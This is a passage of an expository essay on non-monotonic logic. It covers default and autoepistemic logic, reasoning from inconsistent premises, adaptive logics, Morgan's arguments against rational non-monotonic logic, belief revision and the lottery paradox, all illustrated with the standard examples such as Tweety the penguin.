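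Conventions of communication work similarly. In McCarthy's example, you hire someone to build a cage for your bird, and he builds it without a top. You can refuse to pay, even if you never told him that the bird could fly. But if the bird is a penguin and you complain that he wasted money on a top, a judge will decide that you should have told him it was a penguin. McCarthy points out that the convention doesn't require most birds to fly. If most birds that people order cages for were flightless, the convention would be inefficient, because customers would have to keep saying so, but it would not lead to wrong conclusions.

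Denecker and colleagues describe an airport customs database that records nationality only for passengers who aren't American. An official who finds no nationality recorded may conclude that the passenger is American. The inference is correct even if nearly all the passengers that day are foreign, so it doesn't rely on what passengers are usually like.

### Two readings of the bird rule

Moore criticized the non-monotonic logic of Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle, which has a symbol for "it is consistent to suppose that". Their axiom about birds is that if something is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that it can fly, then it can fly. McDermott suggested reading this as "most birds can fly". Moore objected that it means the only birds that can't fly are the ones the reasoner can infer can't fly. In his view, McDermott and Doyle had confused default reasoning with autoepistemic reasoning.

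Either reading can be true while the other is false. Suppose an aviary has 100 birds, 95 of which can fly, and the keeper doesn't know which five can't. Most of the birds can fly, but the axiom is false because the keeper can consistently suppose that each of the five can fly. Now suppose that only five can fly and the keeper knows which 95 can't. The axiom is true, although most of the birds can't fly.

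Moore didn't discuss Reiter's default logic, but Denecker and colleagues argue that the same criticism applies to it. Reiter replaced "most birds can fly" with a rule for drawing conclusions in the absence of contrary information, then formalized the rule. Denecker and colleagues trace several familiar problems with default logic to this replacement.

Most Swedes are blond, and most Japanese people have black hair. If you know only that Boris is Swedish or Japanese, you can reasonably conclude that his hair is blond or black. Default logic doesn't allow this without a further rule for people who are Swedish or Japanese, because each of the original rules requires you to know which of the two he is. If you then learn that Boris has black hair, it seems reasonable to conclude that he is Japanese, but default logic needs yet another rule for that. Preferential models allow the conclusion about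 hair color without an extra rule, because in them whatever follows from "Boris is Swedish" and also from "Boris is Japanese" follows from "Boris is Swedish or Japanese".

A rule can also allow too many conclusions. Most Quakers are doves and most Republicans are hawks, nobody is both, and some people are neither. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Default logic yields two extensions, one in which he is a dove and one in which he is a hawk. Denecker and colleagues object that we already know at least one of the rules fails for Nixon, and quite possibly both do, so it would be more rational to apply neither. A skeptical reasoner accepts only what holds in both extensions, but she still concludes that he is a dove or a hawk, even though he may be neither.

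Konolige (1988), in *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic*, held that the two logics have different motivations but both contain indexical elements. Denecker and colleagues go further and regard default logic as the better autoepistemic logic. Suppose the only premise is "if I believe that the shop is open, then it is open". Moore's test accepts a set containing "the shop is open", because step 2 adds "I believe that the shop is open" and the premise then implies that it is open, so the belief supports itself. Reiter's test rejects the set because it rebuilds the beliefs from the facts and never derives the prerequisite of the corresponding rule.

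McDermott had found that one version of his logic, which assumes that whatever the reasoner believes is true, was monotonic. Moore used self-supporting beliefs to explain this puzzling result. On his account, a reasoner who assumes she is infallible could end up believing anything, so no sentence is absent from every acceptable set of beliefs. An observer therefore can't conclude that she lacks any particular belief, and such conclusions were the only source of non-monotonicity.

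Whether the inference about Tweety is defeasible therefore depends on which reading is used as the premise. A penguin shows that McDermott and Doyle's axiom was false, just as it does with "all birds fly."

### Premises that contradict one another

Suppose a detective's file contains two statements:

- Ann was in the kitchen and the kettle was on (p and q).
- Bob was in the garden and it was raining (s and t).

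A detective concludes from two statements in her file that the kettle was on (q) and that Bob was in the garden (s). Someone then adds a third statement, "Ann was not in the kitchen" (not p). The file is now inconsistent, so classical logic derives every sentence from it, including "the moon is made of cheese". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* calls consequence relations with this property explosive, and those without it paraconsistent. Classical logic remains monotonic here, because q still follows, along with every other sentence. To avoid believing everything, the detective has to use a different consequence relation.

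Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, based such relations on maximal consistent subsets. A maximal consistent subset of some premises is a consistent selection from them to which no further premise can be added without contradiction. The detective's file now has two:

- "p and q" together with "s and t"
- "not p" together with "s and t"

An inevitable consequence follows from every maximal consistent subset, and a weak consequence follows from at least one. Before the third statement was added, the file was consistent, so its only maximal consistent subset was the whole file, and q and s were both inevitable consequences. Now s is still an inevitable consequence, but q isn't, because it doesn't follow from the second subset. Inevitable consequence is therefore non-monotonic. But the detective never went beyond her premises, since q was half of the first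 statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of reasoning corrective and contrasts it with ampliative reasoning.

Weak consequence, by contrast, is monotonic. If a conclusion follows from a consistent selection of premises, that selection is still available after we add more premises. We can extend it to a maximal consistent subset of the larger set, and the conclusion still follows from that subset. The disadvantage is that weak consequences can conflict. Both p and "not p" are now weak consequences of the detective's file.

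Rescher and Manor considered weak consequence too broad and inevitable consequence too narrow. They proposed selecting preferred maximal consistent subsets and accepting what follows from all of them. If the detective trusts the first witness more than the third, for example, she can prefer the first subset, and q is a conclusion again. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, and Gerhard Brewka, in his theory of preferred subtheories, also draw conclusions from preferred maximal consistent subsets.

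A more cautious approach sets aside every premise that belongs to a smallest inconsistent group and uses only the rest. In the detective's file, this leaves only "s and t". The two approaches differ if the third witness instead says that Ann was not in the kitchen and the kettle was on. The witnesses then disagree about Ann but agree about the kettle. It is an inevitable consequence that the kettle was on, because both subsets contain a statement that entails it. The cautious approach discards both statements, so it does not yield this conclusion.

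Whether q was defeasible is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts corrective reasoning as defeasible because the detective may retract a valid inference. But on Pollock's test, a conclusion is defeasible only if a reasoner can rationally reject it while still accepting all the premises, and the detective no longer accepts "p and q". We could instead treat her premise as "a witness stated that Ann was in the kitchen and the kettle was on". She still accepts that, so her conclusion is defeasible even on Pollock's test, but it is then also ampliative, because the witness could be wrong.

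### Adaptive logics and the choice of a standard

Batens's adaptive logics treat corrective and ampliative reasoning in the same way. Each has three parts:

- a monotonic lower limit logic, whose rules hold without exception
- a set of abnormalities, which the reasoner presumes to be false until the premises show otherwise
- a strategy for cases in which the premises show that some abnormality is true but not which one

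In an ampliative example, the lower limit logic is classical logic, and the abnormalities are statements that some things of a kind have a property and others lack it. From "some swans are white", a reasoner can classically derive "either all swans are white, or some are and some aren't". The second alternative is an abnormality, so she presumes it is false and concludes that all swans are white. If she adds the premise that some swan isn't white, she has to withdraw the conclusion.

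In a corrective example, the lower limit logic is paraconsistent and the abnormalities are contradictions. Suppose a duty roster contains "Ann is not on duty" and "Ann or Cara is on duty". In classical logic, "Cara is on duty" follows. In the paraconsistent logic, only "either Cara is on duty, or Ann both is and isn't on duty" follows, because the roster may be contradictory. A reasoner who presumes that there is no contradiction about Ann concludes that Cara is on duty, but withdraws this conclusion if someone adds "Ann is on duty".

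The strategy matters when it is unclear where the contradiction lies. Suppose the roster contains these five statements, adapted from an example by Batens:

- Ann is not on duty.
- Bob is not on duty.
- Ann or Bob is on duty.
- Ann or Cara is on duty.
- Bob or Cara is on duty.

The first three premises imply that there is a contradiction about Ann or about Bob. Under a strategy called Reliability, we don't trust the roster about either of them, so nothing follows about Cara. Under another strategy, Minimal Abnormality, we assume no more contradictions than necessary. If the contradiction is about Ann, then Bob really isn't on duty, and if it is about Bob, then Ann really isn't. In either case, it follows that Cara is on duty.

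Batens (2020), in *Devising the Set of Abnormalities for a Given Defeasible Rule*, reports that an inconsistency-adaptive logic of this kind gives exactly the classical consequences of consistent premises. In classical logic, every sentence follows from inconsistent premises, so these adaptive logics never allow a conclusion that classical logic doesn't. They are still non-monotonic, so adding premises can remove a conclusion even if the original premises entailed it.

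In his earlier paper, Batens remarks that the distinction between corrective and ampliative logics makes no technical difference. The distinction depends on which logic the user adopts as the standard of deduction. By the classical standard, the two-line roster already contained "Cara is on duty", but someone who takes the paraconsistent logic as her standard will say that it didn't and that the inference is ampliative. *Towards the unification of inconsistency handling mechanisms* (Batens 2000) shows that adaptive logics can also express the relations Rescher and Manor defined from maximal consistent subsets.

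### Monotonic arguments, non-monotonic verdicts

Systems that weigh arguments against one another can use a monotonic logic and still produce non-monotonic results. *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* (Hunter, 2018) describes deductive argumentation, in which an argument consists of premises and a claim that they entail in a chosen base logic. If the base logic is classical, the premises must also be consistent, and each must be needed to entail the claim. One argument attacks another by contradicting its claim or its premises.

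Adding a statement to the knowledge base can create new arguments but never destroys old ones. It can, however, change which arguments the reasoner accepts. If the knowledge base contains only "a", she accepts the argument for "a". If we add "not a", that argument remains, but an equally good argument attacks it, and a cautious reasoner accepts neither. The difference between having an argument and accepting it mirrors the difference between weak and inevitable consequence. In the classical version, there is an argument for a claim exactly when the claim is a weak consequence of the knowledge base.

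Hunter shows how to represent default rules this way. Suppose Sid takes the metro on workdays if things are normal. Today is a workday, and the knowledge base includes the assumption that things are normal, so the reasoner concludes in one step of modus ponens that Sid takes the metro. Then we add that Sid is working at home, and that things are not normal if he is working at home. This creates a new argument that attacks the assumption of normality, and the reasoner withdraws the conclusion that Sid takes the metro.

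Listing the assumption as a premise makes the conclusion deductive, as with McCarthy's axiom about birds. The conclusion is then retracted because the premises are inconsistent, rather than because the evidence was inconclusive. The retraction looks the same from outside, so one can't tell which caused it without knowing how the system represents the assumption.

Some argumentation systems build their arguments non-monotonically. In defeasible logic programming, some rules apply only if the program can't prove a particular statement from everything it treats as certain. Adding that statement can remove an argument that uses such a rule, not just change whether the argument is accepted. Default logic can serve as a base logic without this effect if each argument has to be consistent only with its own premises, as in Hunter's version.

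### The content of an inconsistent file

The claim that the detective didn't go beyond her premises is straightforward if the file is consistent. If it is inconsistent, we have to decide what its content is. On the classical definition, its content is every sentence, because no possible world makes all three statements true. No inference from the file would then be ampliative, not even the inference to a moon made of cheese. Measuring the added information doesn't help, because the file already has infinitely many bits. Subtracting its information from that of the file plus a conclusion gives infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

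Rescher and Manor wanted their theory to provide a basis for talking about the content of inconsistent premises. If the file's content is its weak consequences, it includes p, "not p", q and s. It includes nothing about the moon, and it excludes the conjunction "p and not p" because no consistent subset of the file entails it. If the content is instead the inevitable consequences, adding a statement to the file can reduce it. Someone who still concluded that the kettle was on would then be going beyond the file's content, even though a witness in the file says it was on.

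Weak consequence seems the better standard for judging whether an inference is ampliative, because adding to a file shouldn't remove any of its content. But the choice makes no difference for the detective's own conclusions. Every inevitable consequence is also a weak consequence and a classical one, so what she accepts doesn't go beyond the file's content on any of the three definitions. Only a paraconsistent standard could make some of her conclusions ampliative, as it does with the conclusion that Cara is on duty.

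### Premises that contribute nothing

A premise can remove a conclusion without being evidence against anything. Suppose it is raining, and the street gets wet if it rains. These premises entail that the street is wet. If we add the premise that Ann has a cat, the conclusion still follows in classical logic. In relevance logic, which Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed, a conclusion follows from several premises taken together only if the derivation uses all of them. The derivation doesn't use the premise about the cat, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises taken together.

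Relevance logicians impose the requirement because of how conditionals are derived. If a conclusion follows from some premises, logicians usually allow us to remove one premise and put it in front of the conclusion as an "if". Suppose "it is raining" follows from "it is raining" and "Ann has a cat". Then from "it is raining" alone we could derive "if Ann has a cat, it is raining", although her cat has nothing to do with the weather. Relevance logicians reject this conditional, so they have to reject the derivation that leads to it.

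Anderson and Belnap kept track of which assumptions each line of a proof depends on, and allowed two lines to be joined with "and" only if they depend on the same ones. This stops anyone from getting around the requirement that every premise be used by joining two separate premises into "it is raining and Ann has a cat" and then inferring "it is raining". But if "it is raining and Ann has a cat" is a single premise, "it is raining" does follow from it. Whether relevance logic is monotonic therefore depends on how the premises are combined.

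Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, requires a derivation to use each premise exactly once. This suits reasoning about resources, where the conclusion states everything you end up with. If you have a dollar and can buy one coffee with it, "a coffee" follows. If you have two dollars and can still buy only one coffee, "a coffee" no longer follows, because you also have a dollar left. Having the same premise twice is different from having it once, so the premises don't form a set. Girard also included a symbol for premises that may be used any number of times or not at all, and adding a premise with this symbol never removes a conclusion.

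The new premise gives no reason to doubt the old conclusion in either case. A cat isn't evidence that the street is dry, and a second dollar doesn't stop you from buying coffee. The conclusions are not defeasible on this account, and they aren't ampliative either.

One could object that these logics don't define non-monotonic consequence relations in the usual sense. If every premise must be used, "it is raining" doesn't follow from "it is raining" and "Ann has a cat", so the relation violates Tarski's condition that the premises are among their own consequences. Logicians generally call such logics substructural and say that they lack weakening, the rule that lets one add idle premises. We can also recover a monotonic relation by asking whether a conclusion follows from some of the premises. Hunter's requirement that an argument have no superfluous premises works this way. Adding "Ann has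 a cat" to an argument's premises would violate the requirement, but adding it to the knowledge base removes no conclusions, because the original argument is still available. Still, the definition of monotonicity mentions only premises and conclusions, so losing a conclusion by adding an idle premise violates monotonicity as much as losing one by adding that a bird is a penguin.

The table gives the answers for each cause, with the premises written as in the examples:

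| Why the conclusion disappears | Example | Defeasible? | Ampliative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence was inconclusive | Birds usually fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies | Yes | Yes |
| A premise was about what the reasoner knows | I would know of an older brother and I know of none, so I have none | No | No |
| The premises became inconsistent | Ann was in the kitchen and the kettle was on, so the kettle was on | Yes for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no on Pollock's test | No, by the classical standard |
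| Not every premise was used | It is raining and rain makes the street wet, so the street is wet | No | No |

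## Whether retraction belongs to the logic or to the reasoner

It is ten o'clock on a Wednesday morning, and Sarah wants to go shopping but dislikes crowds. Most adults are at work and most children are at school, so she concludes that the mall won't be crowded. Then she remembers that it is the 15th, when the shops there give seniors a 25 per cent discount, and concludes that it will be. Then she remembers that the health department has just warned seniors to avoid crowds because of a flu epidemic, and changes her mind again.

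The example of Sarah comes from *The Nature of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Morgan 2000), which argues that she uses ordinary monotonic logic throughout but applies it to a picture of the world that changes. Morgan argues this even though Sarah never gives up a premise, which makes the example look like a clear case for a non-monotonic logic.

### Israel's objection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on non-monotonic logic holds that monotonic logics "do not allow for a retraction of inferences". If so, anyone who wants to model retraction needs another kind of logic. Israel (1980), published in the same year as three founding papers of non-monotonic logic, objected that the motivation for such work rests on "a confusion of proof-theoretic with epistemological issues". This would mean confusing the question of which sentences can be derived from which with the question of what someone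 should believe.

Harman's separation of logic from reasoning supports this objection. The woman at the closed bakery breaks no rule of classical logic when she changes her mind. If logic is only about what follows from what, no logic allows or forbids retraction. On Harman's account, she should weigh conservatism against coherence, and neither is a rule for deriving sentences. Conservatism means changing her beliefs only for a positive reason and as little as possible, while coherence includes explaining as much as she can.

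Israel also argued that much of default reasoning is beyond any logic. In *Default Reasoning Using Monotonic Logic*, Nutter (1983) reports his point that a reasoner can't use a logic to decide which generalizations are worth having or how to resolve conflicts between the conclusions they lead to.

One reply is that retraction needs a precise theory whatever we call it. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Jon Doyle built a "truth maintenance system", a program that records what each belief in a database depends on so that it can withdraw the right ones. A belief may depend on the absence of another. For example, the database may include the belief that a meeting is on Wednesday as long as nothing indicates another day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* notes that even in fairly simple cases it was hard to see what such a program should conclude,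 and that this gave people a reason to develop non-monotonic logics. Israel could accept this and still call these logics theories of belief.

### Morgan's impossibility proof

Morgan gives a simple recipe for defining a consequence relation that is non-monotonic but useless. We choose a number, say five. If there are at most five premises, every sentence that uses only their vocabulary follows from them, except the premises themselves. If there are more than five, nothing follows. "The cat sat on the mat" and "the dog is brown" then imply that the dog sat on the cat, and also that the cat did not sit on the mat, but not that it sat there. If we add four more premises, none of these conclusions follows.

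So non-monotonicity alone doesn't make a relation interesting. Muravitsky (2022), in *Two Modes of Nonmonotonic Consequence*, suggests two conditions for calling a non-monotonic relation logical relative to some monotonic logic. Whatever follows from a set of premises in the monotonic logic must also follow under the relation, and whatever the monotonic logic derives from one of the relation's conclusions must also be a conclusion from the same premises. The relation about the cat and the dog meets neither condition if the monotonic logic is classical, whereas the relations defined by preferential models meet both.

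Morgan demands something different, that a consequence relation match what it is rational to believe. He represents a person's beliefs by an ordering of sets of sentences. X ≤ Y means that the sentences in X, taken together, are no more acceptable to her than those in Y. She doesn't need to assign numbers, and she may be unable to compare some sets. We may count any orderings we like as rational, provided that they and the consequence relation meet four conditions:

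- **Transitivity:** if X ≤ Y and Y ≤ Z, then X ≤ Z.
- **Subset principle:** a set is never more acceptable than a part of it, because a theory that makes more claims is harder to support.
- **Soundness:** if A follows from X, then X ≤ {A} in every rational ordering.
- **Completeness:** if X ≤ {A} in every rational ordering, then A follows from X.

Now suppose that "Tweety flies" follows from "Tweety is a bird".

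1. By soundness, "bird" ≤ "flies" in every rational ordering.
2. By the subset principle, "bird" and "penguin" together ≤ "bird".
3. By transitivity, "bird" and "penguin" together ≤ "flies".
4. By completeness, "Tweety flies" follows from "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety is a penguin".

The same steps work for any premises and any conclusion, so every consequence relation that meets the conditions is monotonic. Morgan concludes that a rational non-monotonic logic is impossible.

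### Whether the conditions already contain monotony

The subset principle and transitivity are hard to reject. A defender of default reasoning should instead question the soundness condition, because it compares the acceptability of the conclusion with that of the premises, while someone who reasons by default asks how acceptable the conclusion is if the premises are true.

The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose you glimpse an animal and are 99 per cent sure that it is a bird. You also think that 95 per cent of birds fly and that the animal can't fly if it isn't a bird. The probability that it flies is then .99 × .95, or about .94. "It flies" is therefore less acceptable to you than "it is a bird", although your beliefs are not irrational. So soundness excludes the inference from "bird" to "flies" even if you never learn that the animal is a penguin.

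Soundness and completeness together amount to the definition that A follows from X if and only if X ≤ {A} in every rational ordering. Adding premises to X can only make X less acceptable, so X ≤ {A} remains true and consequence must be monotonic. Replacing "every rational ordering" with "most" doesn't help, as Morgan notes, since the argument applies to each ordering separately.

Adding premises to X can make A less acceptable. For example, Tweety is less likely to fly given that it is a penguin. Monotony for degrees of belief, the counterpart of the subset principle, is therefore false.

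Morgan's second proof does use conditional beliefs, so this reply doesn't answer it. Suppose we say that "Tweety flies" follows from "Tweety is a bird" if every rational person thinks that Tweety more likely than not flies, given that it is a bird. Morgan assumes that a rational person's beliefs are still rational after that person supposes something further, such as that Tweety is a penguin. But then the people who must agree that Tweety probably flies include those who already suppose that it is a penguin. If every rational person must accept a conclusion in this way, no additional premise could remove it.

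Here the defender should question the word "every". In a preferential model, a conclusion follows relative to one ordering of worlds by normality, and someone who already supposes that Tweety is a penguin has a different ordering. Morgan would object that logic is not psychology, so what follows from what can't depend on one person's expectations. The defender can answer that part of the theory is universal. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor proved that cut and cautious monotony hold in every preferential model, so these rules constrain anyone who reasons from such an ordering. A conditional such as "birds normally fly" is preferentially entailed by other conditionals only if it holds in every preferential model where they hold, and this entailment is monotonic, as Morgan's argument would lead us to expect.

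If this answer is correct, Morgan is still partly right. The conclusion that Tweety flies depends on information about birds, which can't be derived from the meanings of "if", "not" and "all". He says that any non-monotonic system contains empirical assumptions and that researchers should state and test them. But a relation isn't irrational just because it uses empirical assumptions.

Morgan's other two proofs are about conditional sentences. One shows that no sentence "if B then A" can always have the same probability as A given B, unless additional evidence never lowers any probability. But evidence can lower a probability. For example, a card drawn from a full deck has a probability of 1/2 of being black, which falls to 0 if we learn that the card is red.

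The remaining proof concerns a familiar method in mathematics. To prove "if B then A", mathematicians assume B and derive A, and once they have proved the conditional, they can use it to get from B to A. Suppose we can always move a premise into an "if" and back again in this way, that cut holds, and that premises follow from themselves. If A follows from X, then:

1. A follows from X together with A and B, because it is one of those premises.
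2. So "if B then A" follows from X and A.
3. By cut, "if B then A" follows from X alone.
4. So A follows from X and B, which is monotony.

Preferential models satisfy cut, so reasoners who use them can't have both directions of the deduction theorem. With the classical "if", which is true whenever its first part is false, they keep one direction. If C follows by default from A and B together, then "if B, then C" follows by default from A. The converse fails. "Tweety is a bird" has the default consequence "Tweety is not a penguin", and therefore also "if Tweety is a penguin, it flies". But adding "Tweety is a penguin" as a premise doesn't yield "Tweety flies". This is a loss, because a default reasoner can't use a conditional she has derived as freely as a mathematician can.

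### Classical logic with changing assumptions

Morgan proposes instead that a person with premises X considers only some of the situations in which X is true, which he calls presupposed models, and concludes whatever holds in all of them. When she gets new information, she may switch to models she wasn't considering before.

He gives a simple way to do this with an ordered list of hypotheses. The reasoner adds each hypothesis to her premises in turn, skipping any that would cause a contradiction, and then uses classical logic. Suppose the list is "penguins don't fly", "birds fly" and "animals don't fly". If she knows only that Tweety is an animal, she can add all three and conclude that it doesn't fly. If she learns that it is also a bird, the second hypothesis implies that it flies, so she skips the third. If she then learns that it is a penguin, the first hypothesis implies that it doesn't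 fly, so she skips the second. Every conclusion follows classically from the enlarged premises, but the conclusion about flying changes twice.

Morgan concludes that non-monotonicity comes from how we use logic rather than from the logic itself. He credits the computer scientist David Poole with reaching the same conclusion about default reasoning in 1988.

However, presupposed models have the same form as the models that many non-monotonic logicians use. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of preferred-model consequence, a function selects some of the models of each set of premises, and a conclusion follows if it is true in all the selected models. Morgan acknowledges an affinity with the preferential models of Kraus and colleagues, although he doubts that the technical details of those models correspond to an independent account of rational belief. He describes a reasoner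 as changing her models and then using classical logic, while Kraus and colleagues describe the same thing as a non-monotonic consequence relation.

### Revising a set of beliefs

The best-known theory of how beliefs should change also uses a monotonic logic. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed it in the 1980s. They represent a person's beliefs as a set K that includes everything its members classically entail. If she learns something consistent with K, she adds it and draws the consequences. If she learns something inconsistent with K, she first gives up enough of K to remove the conflict, keeping as much as is reasonable, and then adds the new belief and draws the consequences. The result of learning A is called "K revised by A".

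In the bakery example, the woman believes that the bakery opens every weekday and that today is a weekday, so K also contains "the bakery is open today". Then she finds it closed. Classical logic shows only that her two original beliefs can't both be true if the bakery is closed. To choose between them, the theory ranks her beliefs by entrenchment, which is how reluctant she is to give up each one. If she is surer of the date than of the opening hours, she gives up "the bakery opens every weekday". She can keep the weaker belief that it opens every weekday except today. She then adds "the bakery is closed today" and draws the classical consequences, including that the bakery is closed on at least one weekday.

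Makinson and Gärdenfors later showed how to translate between this theory and non-monotonic consequence. We hold K fixed, as a set of background expectations, and define:

- B follows by default from A if and only if B is in K revised by A.

Suppose K consists of the sentences "if Tweety is a bird, it flies" and "if Tweety is a penguin, it is a bird that doesn't fly", together with their consequences. "Tweety is a bird" is consistent with K, so the reasoner revises by adding it, and the revised set contains "Tweety flies". "Tweety is a bird and a penguin" is inconsistent with K, because K implies that Tweety is not a penguin. If the conditional about birds is less entrenched than the one about penguins, the reasoner gives it up, and the revised set contains "Tweety does not fly". So "Tweety flies" follows by default from "Tweety is a bird" but not from "Tweety is a bird and a penguin". The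 default relation is therefore non-monotonic, even though every derivation was classical.

The translation also carries over objections. One of the theory's postulates is that if B is consistent with K revised by A, then revising K by "A and B" keeps everything in K revised by A. This postulate translates to rational monotony, so anyone who agrees with Stalnaker that we should suspend judgment about whether Satie was French has to reject both.

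The theory doesn't separate logic from belief as sharply as Harman does. K contains all the consequences of a person's beliefs, including countless trivial ones, and revising K by consistent information always gives a consistent result. Harman accepts neither idealization. He thinks trivial consequences would clutter the mind, and that conservatism can justify living with a contradiction.

Another criticism is that K and A alone don't determine the result. Two people with the same beliefs about the bakery could revise them differently if one was surer of the date and the other of the opening hours. *Belief Revision* goes further, arguing that the revision operators in theories based on postulates are ill-defined and that we should study revision within an independently motivated theory of knowledge.

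### Probabilities and acceptance

Suppose the probability that something flies is .95 given that it is a bird and .01 given that it is a penguin. Both statements can be true at once. For example, a survey might list 10,000 birds, of which 9,500 fly, and 100 of the birds might be listed as penguins, including one flying bird that somebody misidentified. When you learn that Tweety is one of the 100, you stop using the 95 per cent figure for Tweety, but you still accept that 95 per cent of the birds in the survey fly.

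Morgan counts probability theory as a non-monotonic system because your confidence that Tweety flies falls from .95 to .01. But you haven't lost any conclusion. You concluded only that Tweety's flying had a probability of .95 given what you knew at the time, and that is still true.

A rule for turning probabilities into conclusions can be non-monotonic even though the probabilities obey fixed mathematical laws. Suppose you accept any statement whose probability given your evidence is at least .9. You accept "Tweety flies" when you know only that Tweety is a bird, and you have to withdraw it when you learn that Tweety is a penguin. If the threshold were exactly 1, you would never have to withdraw a conclusion unless you learned something that previously had a probability of 0.

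Kyburg grants that one could in principle avoid non-monotonicity by never accepting anything uncertain, but points out that people don't work this way. An engineer designing a tool takes the strength of the steel as given and deduces other things from it, although the measurement might be wrong. Harman adds that finite creatures can't use probabilities for everything, because the memory and computation they would need can grow exponentially.

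Kyburg suggests that the threshold depends on the stakes. If nobody will ever offer you odds longer than about 10 to 1, you may as well treat a probability above .9 as certainty. So a conclusion can also disappear when the evidence stays the same. Morgan imagines that you know only that Tweety is a bird and have to say whether it can fly. You should say "yes" if you win $10,000 for a correct "yes" and lose nothing otherwise, but "no" if you pay $10,000 for a wrong "yes" and win nothing otherwise. Choosing an answer may be different from believing it, but a program that only reports its answers would behave like one that had lost a conclusion, even though nobody had told it anything new about Tweety.

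### The lottery paradox

Thresholds also lead to the lottery paradox, which Kyburg introduced in 1961. Pollock's case of the million tickets is an example. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, a threshold of .99 means you accept of each ticket that it will lose. If you also accept whatever follows from your accepted statements taken together, you must accept that every ticket will lose, which you know is false.

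The contradiction depends on combining the conclusions. You can accept as a single statement that the first ten tickets will all lose, because its probability is .99, but for the first eleven the probability is .989, which is too low. Kyburg therefore gives up the combining step. He holds that you should accept anything that follows from one accepted statement, but not everything that follows from several together. He will say of any one ticket that it won't win, but if asked whether several tickets will all lose, when that isn't probable enough to accept, he will say that he doesn't know and give the probability. Likewise, he thinks a deductive argument obliges you to accept its conclusion only if you accept the conjunction of its premises.

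This has a drawback, because people normally combine what they accept without checking how probable the combination is. Preferential models allow them to combine sentences this way, because if two sentences are each true in all the most normal worlds, so is their conjunction. The lottery paradox doesn't arise in these models, but if we treat all the tickets alike, every possible winner is equally normal, and we can't conclude that any particular ticket will lose. Pollock's theory has the same result. Lehner (1989), in *Inference Policies*, says that most defeasible logics are subject to some form of the paradox, but argues that they can still suit settings where cues are designed to help people reach correct conclusions and people learn of mistakes in time to undo them.

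Israel raised a related problem for anyone who reasons by default. A sensible reasoner knows that some of its beliefs are false, so it seems that its beliefs must be inconsistent. Perlis points out in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* that a reasoner with the beliefs A, B and "one of my beliefs is false" can't derive a contradiction unless it also knows which beliefs it has. But some reasoners do know this. A zookeeper, for example, might use a default rule to conclude that each of 1,000 birds can fly, and keep a list of these conclusions. He knows that such rules sometimes fail, so he also believes that at least one conclusion on the list is wrong. If he combines all these beliefs, he gets a contradiction. Perlis concludes that a theory of common sense must explain how to handle inconsistency. Kyburg would again tell the zookeeper not to combine his conclusions.

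Nutter tries to avoid withdrawing anything by adding the word "presumably" to a monotonic logic. "Birds fly" becomes "if something is a bird, presumably it flies", where "presumably" means roughly that there is reason to believe it. If we learn that Tweety can't fly, we add "Tweety does not fly" and keep "presumably Tweety flies", just as we kept the probability of .95. If one or more premises contain "presumably", the conclusion gets just one. Nutter argues that counting the "presumably"s would be a poor measure of certainty, since some generalizations are much more reliable than others. But this rule lets us combine 1,000 statements of the form "presumably this ticket will lose" into "presumably every ticket will lose", although we know that one will win.

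Perlis counts a statement as a belief if a person is willing to use it as a step in planning what to do. Suppose you think your car is probably where you parked it. If you check the bus times in case it isn't, you believe only that it is probably there. If you make no other arrangements, you believe that it is there, even if you say you are uncertain. So a reasoner who acts on "Tweety flies" has a belief to withdraw when she learns that Tweety is a penguin, even if "presumably Tweety flies" remains in her records.

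### What depends on the word "logic"

Part of this dispute is about what "logic" means. Harman distinguishes its use for the theory of implication from its use for the theory of reasoning. In *Some Remarks on the Place of Logic in Knowledge Representation* (1983), Israel argues that the place of logic in that field depends on what one means by the term. Kyburg, commenting on Israel's view that real inference is often not deductive, says it seems unimportant whether we call such inference a logic.

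In the first sense, Sarah's logic can be classical throughout. In the second, a theory of what she should conclude from what she remembers has to be non-monotonic, because she should withdraw some conclusions as she remembers more. These claims are compatible, and the translation from belief revision lets us restate one description in terms of the other. Both descriptions fit her retractions, so we can't tell from them whether the rules by which she derives one sentence from another are monotonic.

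Other disagreements remain whichever way we use the word. One is whether Sarah, if she accepts that the mall will be quiet and that the buses will be on time, is entitled to accept their conjunction. Morgan says that how people actually change their models of the world is an empirical matter, and that anyone who recommends one way of changing them has to defend the recommendation. Kraus and colleagues think that reasonable ways of drawing conclusions satisfy cautious monotony, so learning something Sarah already expected shouldn't make her give up any other conclusion. Moving this principle from logic to the theory of belief doesn't settle whether it is correct.

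## Conclusions that go beyond the premises under a monotonic rule

Some consequence relations yield conclusions that the premises don't entail, yet adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The older-brother example is the reverse, since an added premise can remove the conclusion that you have no older brother, although that conclusion never went beyond its premises. The simplest examples of the monotonic kind come from David Makinson's textbook *Bridges from Classical to Nonmonotonic Logic* (2005), which uses them as intermediate steps between classical and nonmonotonic logic. Makinson describes them as perfectly monotonic.

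### Fixed background assumptions

To define such a relation, we choose a set K of background assumptions that a reasoner takes for granted without stating them as premises. A conclusion follows from premises A if classical logic derives it from A and K together, so the set of consequences of A is Cn(K ∪ A). Makinson calls this pivotal-assumption consequence.

Suppose a rule lets us infer from a set of premises A whatever follows classically from A together with a fixed set of background assumptions K. If K contains only "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies", we can infer "Tweety flies" from "Tweety is a bird". The premise alone doesn't entail this conclusion, so the inference is ampliative on the usual definition. But the rule is monotonic, because adding premises to A never removes anything from K ∪ A, and whatever follows classically from a set also follows from any larger set that contains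 it.

If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin and can't fly, and add "Tweety does not fly" to the premises, "Tweety flies" still follows. The two sentences contradict each other, so every other sentence follows too. A sensible person would drop from K the assumption that Tweety flies if it is a bird. Each choice of K defines a different relation, so she would be switching to another relation rather than retracting a conclusion within the old one.

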